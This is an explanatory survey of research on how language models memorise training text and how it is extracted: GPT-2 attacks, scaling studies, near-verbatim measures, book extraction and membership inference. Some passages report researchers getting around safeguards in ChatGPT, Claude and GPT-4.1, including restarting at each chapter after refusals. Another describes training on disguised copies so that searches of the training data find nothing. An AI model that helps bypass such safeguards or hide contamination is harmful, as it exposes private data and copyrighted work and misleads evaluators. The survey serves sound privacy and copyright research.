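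Many memorised passages ran beyond the 256 tokens of a sample. Carlini and colleagues extended one sample of source code to a complete file of 1,450 lines by having GPT-2 continue it. They used a form of beam search because greedy decoding often failed to reproduce long passages. Wallace and colleagues report that the model could also produce 264 lines of the Bitcoin program with six minor mistakes. The researchers could almost never recover the code's authorship notices or terms of use, which were often in a separate file. Someone who used the output could not tell whose code it was or what its licence allowed.

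### How much of the output was copied

The 604 samples are 0.1% of the 600,000. Carlini and colleagues call this an extremely loose lower bound, because they examined only 1,800 samples and the other 598,200 must contain more copies. But the 33.5% success rate can't be applied to the rest, since the researchers deliberately chose samples with extreme scores. The true share is between 0.1% and 33.5%, probably much nearer 0.1%.

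It is also the share of samples that contain some copied text. A sample could count even if the model copied only one distinctive sentence and composed the rest. The false murder accusation described earlier also mixed copied and composed text.

Ten of the 604 samples were lists of numbers or dates, which may not count as memorisation in the narrower sense. The number sequences GPT-2 produced included whole numbers in order and the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The model could have learned such patterns from many pages. Removing all ten would still leave 594 samples, including the random strings.

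Automated checking later gave a better estimate. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues prompted the largest GPT-2 with five-token extracts from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens. They looked for runs of 50 tokens that also occurred word for word in 9 TB of public web text. They chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older web text and finding no accidental overlap of more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations.

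By this measure, 0.135% of GPT-2's tokens were copied. This is a share of the text, so it isn't directly comparable to the original 0.1%, which is a share of samples. If copied runs made up a quarter of each sample they appeared in, about 0.5% of samples would contain one. The collection doesn't include all of WebText, so the search must have missed some copies. A match also doesn't prove that WebText contained the passage, although 50 tokens in a row are very unlikely to match by chance.

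Nasr and colleagues found 165,628 different 50-token sequences and estimated that further sampling would raise the total to at least 692,314. These figures can't be compared directly with the 604 samples, because a single copied sample of 256 tokens would contain 207 overlapping sequences. They still support Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that earlier extraction attacks had produced far more training text than anyone had been able to verify.

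They estimate that the original attack verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. This seems to count each sample as one item among roughly 10 billion tokens. The share by length must be larger, since 604 passages of only 50 tokens each would make up about 0.0003% of the data. Either way, the attack recovered a tiny part of WebText, and the researchers could not choose which part. It demonstrated that an attacker could obtain some people's details, but not those of a particular person.

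The attack doesn't show how often GPT-2's users would have received copied text, because few people start with an empty prompt or a temperature of 10. But the prompts didn't ask for copied text, and the scores only located copies that the model had already produced. Carlini and colleagues also found at least one memorised passage in output unrelated to the attack, a set of 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published from GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3.

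## What makes a passage extractable

Whether a language model reproduces a given passage depends on the prompt, the number of times the passage occurred in training, the size of the model and how long it trained. The measured rate also depends on how the tester samples the output and how exact a copy has to be to count. This helps explain why the earlier estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%.

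### The text before the passage

Carlini and colleagues used the digits of pi to show how much the prompt matters. After "3.14159", greedy decoding from GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits correctly. A form of beam search got 500 digits right from the same prompt. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", greedy decoding alone produced 799 correct digits, and with "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" it produced 824.

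The model's parameters were the same each time, so they already contained the information needed for 824 digits when the first prompt produced only 25. One likely reason for the difference is that many web pages give only a few decimal places of pi before other text. A prompt that resembles the start of a long list of digits makes more digits the likelier continuation. Greedy decoding also can't go back after a mistake, so every later prediction builds on the wrong digit.

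The prompt mattered as much for the passages from the original attack as it did for pi, which appears on a great many pages. When the researchers reused the short web prompts that had led to 273 memorised samples, they couldn't reliably reproduce any of the samples, because sampling had reached each passage partly by luck. When they supplied all the text leading up to each passage, GPT-2 reproduced nearly every one with high probability.

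A tester who tries a short prompt and sees no copying can't conclude that the model hasn't memorised the passage, because a longer prompt might still extract it. The need for a longer prompt also gives some protection against an attacker who wants a particular passage, since that person often won't have the text that comes before it.

### Links repeated on a single page

To find out how often a passage must occur before GPT-2 memorises it, Carlini and colleagues needed similar passages that occurred different numbers of times. They found some on one page of pastebin.com, a site where people post plain text. The page listed Reddit users who often posted on certain topics, and it repeated some links to Reddit discussions many times. Each link ended with a six-character identifier and a title.

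The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the opening that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations with each. Lucky guesses can't explain the matches, because there are about 2.2 billion possible identifiers if they consist of digits and lower-case letters. For links that didn't appear, they made the task easier by supplying the identifier, which left the model only the title to complete, and by using beam search.

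| Occurrences on the page | Largest GPT-2 | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | Yes | Yes | With help |
| 113 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 76 | Yes | With help | No |
| 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 51 (two links) | Yes | With help | No |
| 35 | Yes | With help | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 (two links) | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No |

*Links that each size of GPT-2 reproduced exactly, from Carlini and colleagues. "With help" means that the model needed the identifier and beam search.*

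The largest model produced every link that occurred 33 times or more, while the smallest produced only the most repeated link, and only with help.

The model made about 12 passes over the data, so it trained on the link with 33 occurrences about 400 times. It trained on the links with 17 occurrences about 200 times and didn't reproduce them. The threshold would probably be different for a model that made only one pass. Repetition also wasn't the only influence, since the medium model produced the links with 64 and 56 occurrences unaided, but not those with 76 and 72. The experiment used only 13 links from one page, so it can show the direction of these effects but not their size.

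### Measuring size, repetition and prompt length

Larger experiments became possible when researchers released models together with their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 GB of web pages, books, code and other text. They could take any passage from the Pile, supply all but the last 50 tokens as the prefix, and check whether greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly.

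A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages. The researchers therefore drew about 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens, with equal numbers from each band of repetition, up to about 900 occurrences. In this sample, the percentage of suffixes a model reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of its size:

$$\text{percentage extracted}\approx a+19\log_{10}N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample, and doubling the size added about six points.

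Repetition also made passages easier to extract. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, and the share they reproduced rose with the logarithm of the number of occurrences. Longer prompts also increased extraction. The largest model reproduced 33% of the suffixes when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text and 65% with 450, a gain of about ten percentage points each time the prompt doubled in length.

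These percentages are high because the researchers chose so much repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token sequences, and the smallest model did so for 4%.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they haven't memorised, which could have produced the same trend. To test this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the repetition-weighted sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. Most of its successes were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses comparable text from outside the model's training data as a control.

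Larger models memorised more in other model families too, but the amount varied so much between families that size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has memorised. Meta trained its OPT models on deduplicated data that only partly overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about 500 times smaller. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to careful preparation of the data or the different mix of text.

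The repetition trend was less regular in T5, a Google model that learns to fill gaps in a text. T5 completed passages with 138 to 158 occurrences more often than those with 159 to 196, and many passages in the first group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. Heavily repeated text often differs from other text in such ways, so counting the copies already in a dataset can't fully isolate the effect of repetition. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by adding sensitive data at six controlled levels of repetition during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

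### Copying without the original prefix

Tests that use the original prefix show how much a model has memorised, but most attackers don't have the training data. Nasr and colleagues measured what they could obtain without it by applying the method they had used on GPT-2 to nine open models. Because these models' training data was public, the researchers could then search it for runs of 50 tokens from the model's output.

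| Model | Parameters | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| RedPajama | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

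*Copied text in a billion tokens from seven of the nine models, from Nasr and colleagues.*

Within each family, the larger models produced more distinct copied sequences. The share of copied output is less informative, because a model that printed the same licence thousands of times would have a high share but reveal very little. The other two models, versions of Pythia trained on the Pile with duplicates removed, had shares of 0.578% and 0.596%. These were slightly higher than the shares for the ordinary versions, so removing duplicate documents doesn't guarantee less copying.

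A billion tokens was also too little to find every memorised sequence. When the researchers generated 500 times as much text with the largest GPT-Neo, they found over 30 million distinct sequences, though their statistical forecast from the first billion tokens had been only 3.6 million. Comparing early rates could also rank models incorrectly. The smaller Pythia model produced more memorised sequences than the largest GPT-Neo at first, but it began to repeat itself sooner and ended with a lower total.

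Nasr and colleagues also tested models with undisclosed training data by comparing their output with a 9 TB collection of web text. Copied text made up 0.094% of the output of a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model and 0.294% of the output of a LLaMA model of about the same size. They attribute such differences mainly to longer training. Developers often train a small model for longer than is strictly efficient because small models are cheaper to run, and the extra training probably increases memorisation. Part of the gap could also arise because the web collection resembles one model's training data more than the other's.

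The researchers compared their results for the largest GPT-Neo with the earlier prefix tests. Of the 5,010 passages the model had reproduced from the original prefix, 1,799, or 36%, also appeared in the output from unrelated prompts. That output contained another 618 passages the prefix tests had missed, probably because those tests used greedy decoding.

### Passages that greedy decoding misses

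Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how greedy decoding can fail to extract a passage, using text from the Pile and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the 50-token suffix right. The correct next token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the original text. If it had chosen the correct token, it would have reproduced the rest perfectly.

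With top-k sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix. A user who repeated the prompt would get the passage about once in six attempts, yet a greedy test would miss that the model had memorised it. Probabilistic extraction avoids this error by calculating the chance directly. The tester already has the suffix, so a single run of the model gives the probability of each token in it, and by the chain rule the product of these is the chance of the whole suffix. The tester must still decide how large that chance has to be to count as extraction.

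Requiring an exact copy causes further misses, since one changed comma is enough to fail the test. In near-verbatim extraction, a copy may contain a small number of changes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allow up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions of tokens in a 50-token suffix. They then add up the probabilities of all the continuations that qualify:

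$$p_{\text{near}}=\sum_{v:\,d(v,s)\le 5}\Pr(v\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the prefix, $s$ is the suffix, and $d(v,s)$ is the smallest number of changes that turns continuation $v$ into $s$. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives over a trillion continuations within two substitutions of the original. The researchers instead use beam search to find the most probable continuations and add up the probabilities of those close enough to $s$, which gives a lower bound on the full sum.

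This shortcut works because a model that has memorised a passage gives little probability to other continuations. For a 50-token suffix to have even a 0.1% chance of being generated, its tokens must have a typical probability of about 87% each. Beam search keeps the continuations made up of such tokens.

The researchers tested passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters.

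| Method | Exact copies only | Up to five changes |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

*Share of passages extracted from OLMo 2, from Cooper and colleagues.*

The loosest definition gives a rate four times as high as the strictest for the same model and passages. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training, so the higher rates under looser definitions weren't simply due to predictable text.

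Exact matching can also understate the effect of model size. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*. When they also counted copies with small changes, they found 76 more passages in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,606 more in the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of the changes were trivial. In one passage, the model had a 77.7% chance of producing a copy that differed only in the spacing around a dash. The researchers suggest the training data may have included several editions of the book.

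### Added documents and chat formats

Most users don't give a model an isolated prefix. A chatbot that searches the web, for example, puts the documents it finds into the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured how such added context affects memorisation, using 50,000 web passages from the Pile and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They calculated the probability of each 32-token suffix after the prefix alone, and again with a related or an unrelated document before the prefix.

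A passage counted as extractable if its probability exceeded about one in nine million, a very low threshold that was chosen to study borderline cases. With Llama 3, 318 passages passed it in at least one of the three conditions when the prefix had 32 tokens, and 858 did when it had 128. The added document also affected the results less when the prefix was longer.

The documents usually made borderline passages less likely, and related documents tended to have a stronger effect than unrelated ones. But some passages became extractable only after the researchers added a document, which the lower overall rate doesn't show. Passages well above the threshold hardly ever changed status.

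Putting the prefix into a chat format reduced measured memorisation much more. In this format the model begins a reply instead of continuing the user's text, so the usual test does not work as intended. A low score can therefore mean that the memorised text is still in the model but harder to extract.

When Nasr and colleagues adapted their usual attack to ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model, only 0.02% of the output was copied from training data, less than for any other model they tested. They then found a way around the chat training that raised the rate about 150-fold. They spent $200 and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing it.

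### Whole books

A model can have a low average rate of memorisation and still have memorised particular works almost in full. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, each time using 50 tokens as the prefix and calculating the probability that the model would generate the next 50. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

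Reportedly, nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, since people quote and copy famous novels all over the web.

The researchers could control how Llama chose its tokens, which users of commercial chatbots generally can't do. Companies also add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether these barriers prevented extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, supplying only a short opening from each book. They had chosen most of the books because Llama 3.1 had memorised them.

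They measured the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order, in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words. A block could contain small gaps where the texts differed, but the words in those gaps didn't count.

| Model | Share of book | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
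| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

*Text recovered from the first Harry Potter novel, from Ahmed and colleagues. Cost covers the main stage of extraction.*

The safeguards failed to some extent in all four models. Gemini and Grok complied without any special technique, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of the Harry Potter novel, but the researchers recovered more text by starting again at each chapter, so its refusals don't show that it hadn't memorised the rest.

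Most combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less of the book, but the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced still came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue it.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, and most figures come from the most successful run. Their procedure recovered 95.8% from Claude and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, but a different one could have narrowed or reversed the gap.

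The minimum length of a match matters as much for books as for shorter passages. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. The method counted matches of only five words, whereas researchers usually require about 37. It also combined the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, producing about 100 times as much text as the book and therefore many more opportunities for chance matches. The prompts contained detailed summaries that could have revealed some of the wording.

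Cooper, who co-wrote both of the other book studies, accepts that the paper also found real copies hundreds of words long, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal a lot of memorised text. But the paper didn't test the method on books the models had never trained on, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorisation.

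## Checking that a passage was memorised and not merely predictable

A model that reproduces a passage from its training data may have memorised it, but it could also have produced the passage because the text is predictable or because the prompt reveals it. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to find out how often the model reproduces similar text that it can't have memorised.

### Prompts that give the answer away

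A text is most predictable when the prompt contains it and tells the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports a test that asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat, word for word, each of 3,000 openings of Wikipedia articles from its training data and 3,000 openings of later articles. The model repeated 70.1% of the training texts exactly and 70.6% of the others. Someone who had tested only the training texts could have concluded that the model had memorised most of them.

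A published method that searches for unusual prompts makes the same mistake, but it is harder to spot there. The method counts a text as memorised if a program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it, on the reasoning that the model must supply whatever the prompt leaves out. The researchers tried it on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt, containing several words of the target text, for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Their result applies to a modified version of the method, because they had loosened its rule for success after finding that prompts that passed the original rule often failed to produce the text. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky remark, but passing this test isn't good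 evidence that it did.

### Matched comparisons

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes matched comparison as a general remedy. The tester collects controls, which are texts from outside the training data that resemble the tested text in source, format and length. The tester then scores the tested text and the controls using the same model, decoding method and rule for choosing prompts. The score is usually the probability that the model continues a prefix with the correct suffix. A text counts as memorised only if it scores above a threshold set by the controls.

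Setting the threshold from the scores of control texts deals with misleading prompts without banning them. An instruction to repeat a text raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the training texts, so the threshold rises too and nothing passes. The same happens with predictable text, such as a sequence of whole numbers, if the controls are equally predictable.

Carlini and colleagues had a similar aim when they ranked GPT-2's output using a second model or a compression program. They compared two measurements of the same text, whereas a matched comparison uses one model to measure different texts. For GPT-2, suitable controls would be web pages first published after December 2017, the cut-off for links in WebText, as long as they didn't quote older pages.

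### Setting the threshold

A conformal test turns the comparison into a decision with a known false positive rate. It ranks the candidate, the text under test, among the controls. With $N$ controls $W_1,\dots,W_N$ and a candidate $s$, the p-value is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+|\{i:\ \mathrm{score}(W_i)\ge \mathrm{score}(s)\}|}{N+1}$$

The numerator counts the candidate itself and every control that scores at least as high. A small p-value means that hardly any control does.

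Suppose a tester has 999 controls and accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The p-value's denominator is 1,000, so its numerator can be at most 10. The candidate counts as one of the ten, so at most nine controls can score as high or higher. The candidate must therefore score higher than the tenth-highest control. If it ties with that control, ten controls score at least as high, the p-value is 0.011, and the candidate fails.

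If the candidate was not in the training data and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, it is one of 1,000 interchangeable texts. It is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties can only make a false positive less likely.

The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 999 controls, the lowest false positive rate it can support is 0.1%, and at that rate the candidate has to score higher than every control. With 50 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, so no candidate could pass at a 1% false positive rate.

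The 1% false positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. With 999 independently drawn controls, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets.

The false positive rate applies to each passage separately, so errors add up when a tester checks many passages. At a rate of 1%, a tester who checked 10,000 passages from outside the training data would expect about 100 false positives. Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% requires a much stricter threshold for each passage, and 5,000 controls would be enough for only 250 passages. If a few errors are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can instead limit the expected share of false positives among the passages that pass.

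A low score does not rule out memorisation, since a longer prefix might still extract the passage. It also does not show that the passage was missing from the training data, since the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

To see how much the controls matter, the researchers tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, and the suffix had either 10 or 50 tokens.

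| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive floor from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false positive rate | 95% | 0.0009% |
| Training passages that passed, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

*Results for OLMo 2 32B, from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*.*

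With 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate, so nearly a quarter of the matches could be due to predictable text, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the floor is almost zero, at 0.04%. The formula adds one to the number of controls the model reproduced, so the model reproduced only one of the 5,000 controls, and that one turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

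The last two rows use the exact probability of each suffix instead of a single greedy attempt. Many 10-token suffixes are so easy to guess that a training passage needs a probability of 95% to stand out from the controls, whereas a 50-token suffix can stand out with a probability of about one in 110,000. The longer suffixes therefore give evidence of memorisation for more passages, even though the model reproduces far fewer of them. Earlier tests on this model counted a 50-token suffix as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%, a cautious threshold for this kind of text.

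Twelve of the controls contained older text, such as passages reused from earlier sources. This contamination makes the test too strict, because text the model may have memorised helps set the threshold. The effect was largest at a false positive rate of about 0.02%, where the single highest-scoring control sets the threshold. Removing the twelve controls raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

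A matched comparison also helps to separate memorisation from a large model's general skill at prediction, because each model's threshold is based on its own scores for the controls. With plain sampling and a false positive rate of 1%, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had memorised an estimated 7.6% of 50-token suffixes, the 13-billion version 9.1% and the 32-billion version 11.4%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate was 3.7% for both larger models.

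### Memorised text that sampling can't reach

A dispute about one book needs a slightly different comparison. The researchers paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, which served as controls. The control for *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. The researchers first removed old quotations from the controls, such as those from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in the later *Hunger Games* novel. For each pair, they then scored overlapping passages throughout both books and set the threshold at the highest score in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

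For *The Da Vinci Code*, the threshold was a probability of $10^{-21}$ for a 50-token suffix, which a suffix reaches if its tokens have a typical probability of 38% each. Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of the novel, compared with 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage passed, so the method doesn't find memorisation in every book that was in the training data.

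These percentages have no false positive rate because overlapping passages from one book are not independent samples. The comparison may also be imperfect, since Llama was probably trained on many reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, which could make its characters and plot easier to predict than those of a novel published after the model's training. But passages covering 55.6% of the book scored at least 100,000 times the threshold, so a small error in the threshold would not change the overall result.

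A memorised passage can still be practically impossible to extract. If the model has a probability $p$ of producing the passage on each attempt, the chance of at least one copy in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of extracting a suffix that the model produces with a small probability $p$. In Cooper and colleagues' example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix, so 20 attempts would suffice. Two nearly identical continuations brought the total to at least 35.8%, so an attacker who would accept any of the three would need only seven attempts. At $p=10^{-21}$, however, an attacker would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand a second.

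*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reserves the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that pass the matched comparison and that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. Within 100,000 attempts per prompt, passages covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* were reproducible word for word, and passages covering 18.7% were reproducible with up to five token changes. The remaining memorised text could matter to a court deciding what a model contains, but ordinary sampling would be very unlikely to reveal it.

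The budget is only an illustration, and sampling isn't always the method that needs the least compute. Beam search recovered exact passages covering 10.4% of the novel with about as much compute as 20 samples per prompt. These included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 samples would probably have missed. But every attempt began with 50 tokens of the original, and the researchers had the book to check the results. An attacker without a copy would have to pick the correct continuation out of thousands of wrong ones.

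### Completing passages deleted from the training data

Some researchers doubt that completing a passage shows that it was in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with GPT-2's design on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led a model to produce the next 25 exactly. A model about the size of the largest GPT-2 completed 151,598 sequences this way. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

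The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the models completed about 1%. A larger share of these were patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Liu and colleagues also searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. Exact deletion had missed these copies because they differed slightly from the deleted text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and reports that many of the memorised sequences came from software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in slightly different versions.

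In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit this. They took three texts too recent to be in existing models' training data, made up to 2,000 disguised copies of each, and briefly trained the models on the copies. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one text word for word from copies in which random tokens had replaced about half of the original ones. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked well, but cutting the text into short pieces mostly failed. A developer could therefore train a model on disguised answers to a public test, search the training data for matching runs of words, and truthfully report finding none.

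*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* accepts that models can complete text whose exact wording they never saw, but disputes that this makes extraction unreliable evidence. A model trained on a near-duplicate has effectively seen the passage, so completing it reflects memorisation. The paper therefore counts a text as part of the training data if the data contains a sufficiently similar version.

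The near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found support this reply for the deletion experiment. The reply works less well for the disguised copies, because a rule that allowed five changes in 50 tokens would miss a copy with half its tokens replaced, although the model had obviously learned the text from such copies. No fixed limit on changes covers every case. The experiments are strong evidence against relying on exact searches of the training data, but little reason to think that models often reproduce long, distinctive passages without having seen something very close to them.

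### How reliable is membership inference?

Membership inference doesn't require the model to reproduce a text, so it would be useful to an author who suspects that a developer used an article without permission. However, the usual methods barely work on large language models.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. They ran them on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, taking members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a method scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. All five methods scored below 0.6 in every domain except GitHub code.

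Some earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7. To find out why, the researchers changed the non-members and left the models alone.

| Method | Matched non-members | Little overlap with training data | Articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the text | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Least probable tokens only | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
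| Loss compared with zlib size | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Loss compared with altered copies | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

*AUC on Wikipedia text for the largest Pythia model, from Duan and colleagues.*

Every method looked better on the third set of non-members. The members dated from before March 2020, while these non-members were newer articles containing names, events and expressions that were missing from the training data. A method could therefore do well by recognising new text, even if the model had memorised nothing. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an even clearer demonstration by Meeus and colleagues, who found that a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, could separate members from non-members almost perfectly on widely used tests.

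This problem could also affect the matched comparison on Wikipedia, because its controls were newer than its training passages. The gap was smaller, and new vocabulary is unlikely to explain why OLMo 2 reproduced 50 tokens exactly. But new vocabulary could account for part of the difference with 10-token suffixes, and could have made the probability thresholds too low.

Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results with matched non-members. Developers now train on enormous datasets, and they often make only about one pass, compared with 12 for GPT-2, so most documents leave little trace. The attacks worked better on models trained for more passes.

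The second reason is that new documents repeat a lot of old wording. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word runs in the matched Wikipedia non-members also occurred in the training data, and for GitHub it was 77%. Membership also becomes hard to define when a text changes slightly. The researchers replaced one random token in each of a set of training texts, then applied a reference-model test that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members as members. The test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts, although nearly all of their content had been in the training data.

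Al Sahili and colleagues report the objection that this kind of test deliberately minimises differences between members and non-members that an attacker might be able to use. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to guess which documents a developer collected, but those differences are a source of error when the aim is to show that the model retained a document.

Stronger methods do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, some with the text in their data and some without it, and checked which group the target model resembled. This attack worked on models with GPT-2's design and up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Training so many copies of a much larger model would be too expensive for most testers.

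A tester can also combine evidence from many documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combine scores from many paragraphs and argue that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has several documents. If the scores followed a normal distribution and the paragraphs were independent, an AUC of 0.56 for one paragraph would become about 0.93 for 100 paragraphs combined. Combining scores would also amplify any small mismatch between members and non-members, so the choice of controls matters even more.

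A low AUC doesn't contradict the evidence from extraction. Suppose a model has clearly memorised 3% of its training passages, which all score higher than any non-member, while the other 97% score like new text. The AUC would be only 0.515, because the 3% hardly affect the average. A tester could still be confident that those few passages were in the training data, but could not tell whether most of the others were.

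### Using membership scores to filter extracted text

An attacker who has generated several continuations needs to decide which one matches the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership inference helps, using 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the Pile. For each passage, they gave GPT-Neo 1.3B a 50-token prefix and had it generate 20 suffixes. Choosing the suffix to which the model assigned the highest probability gave the correct one for 50.8% of the prefixes. The best of the more elaborate membership scores raised this to only 51.3%.

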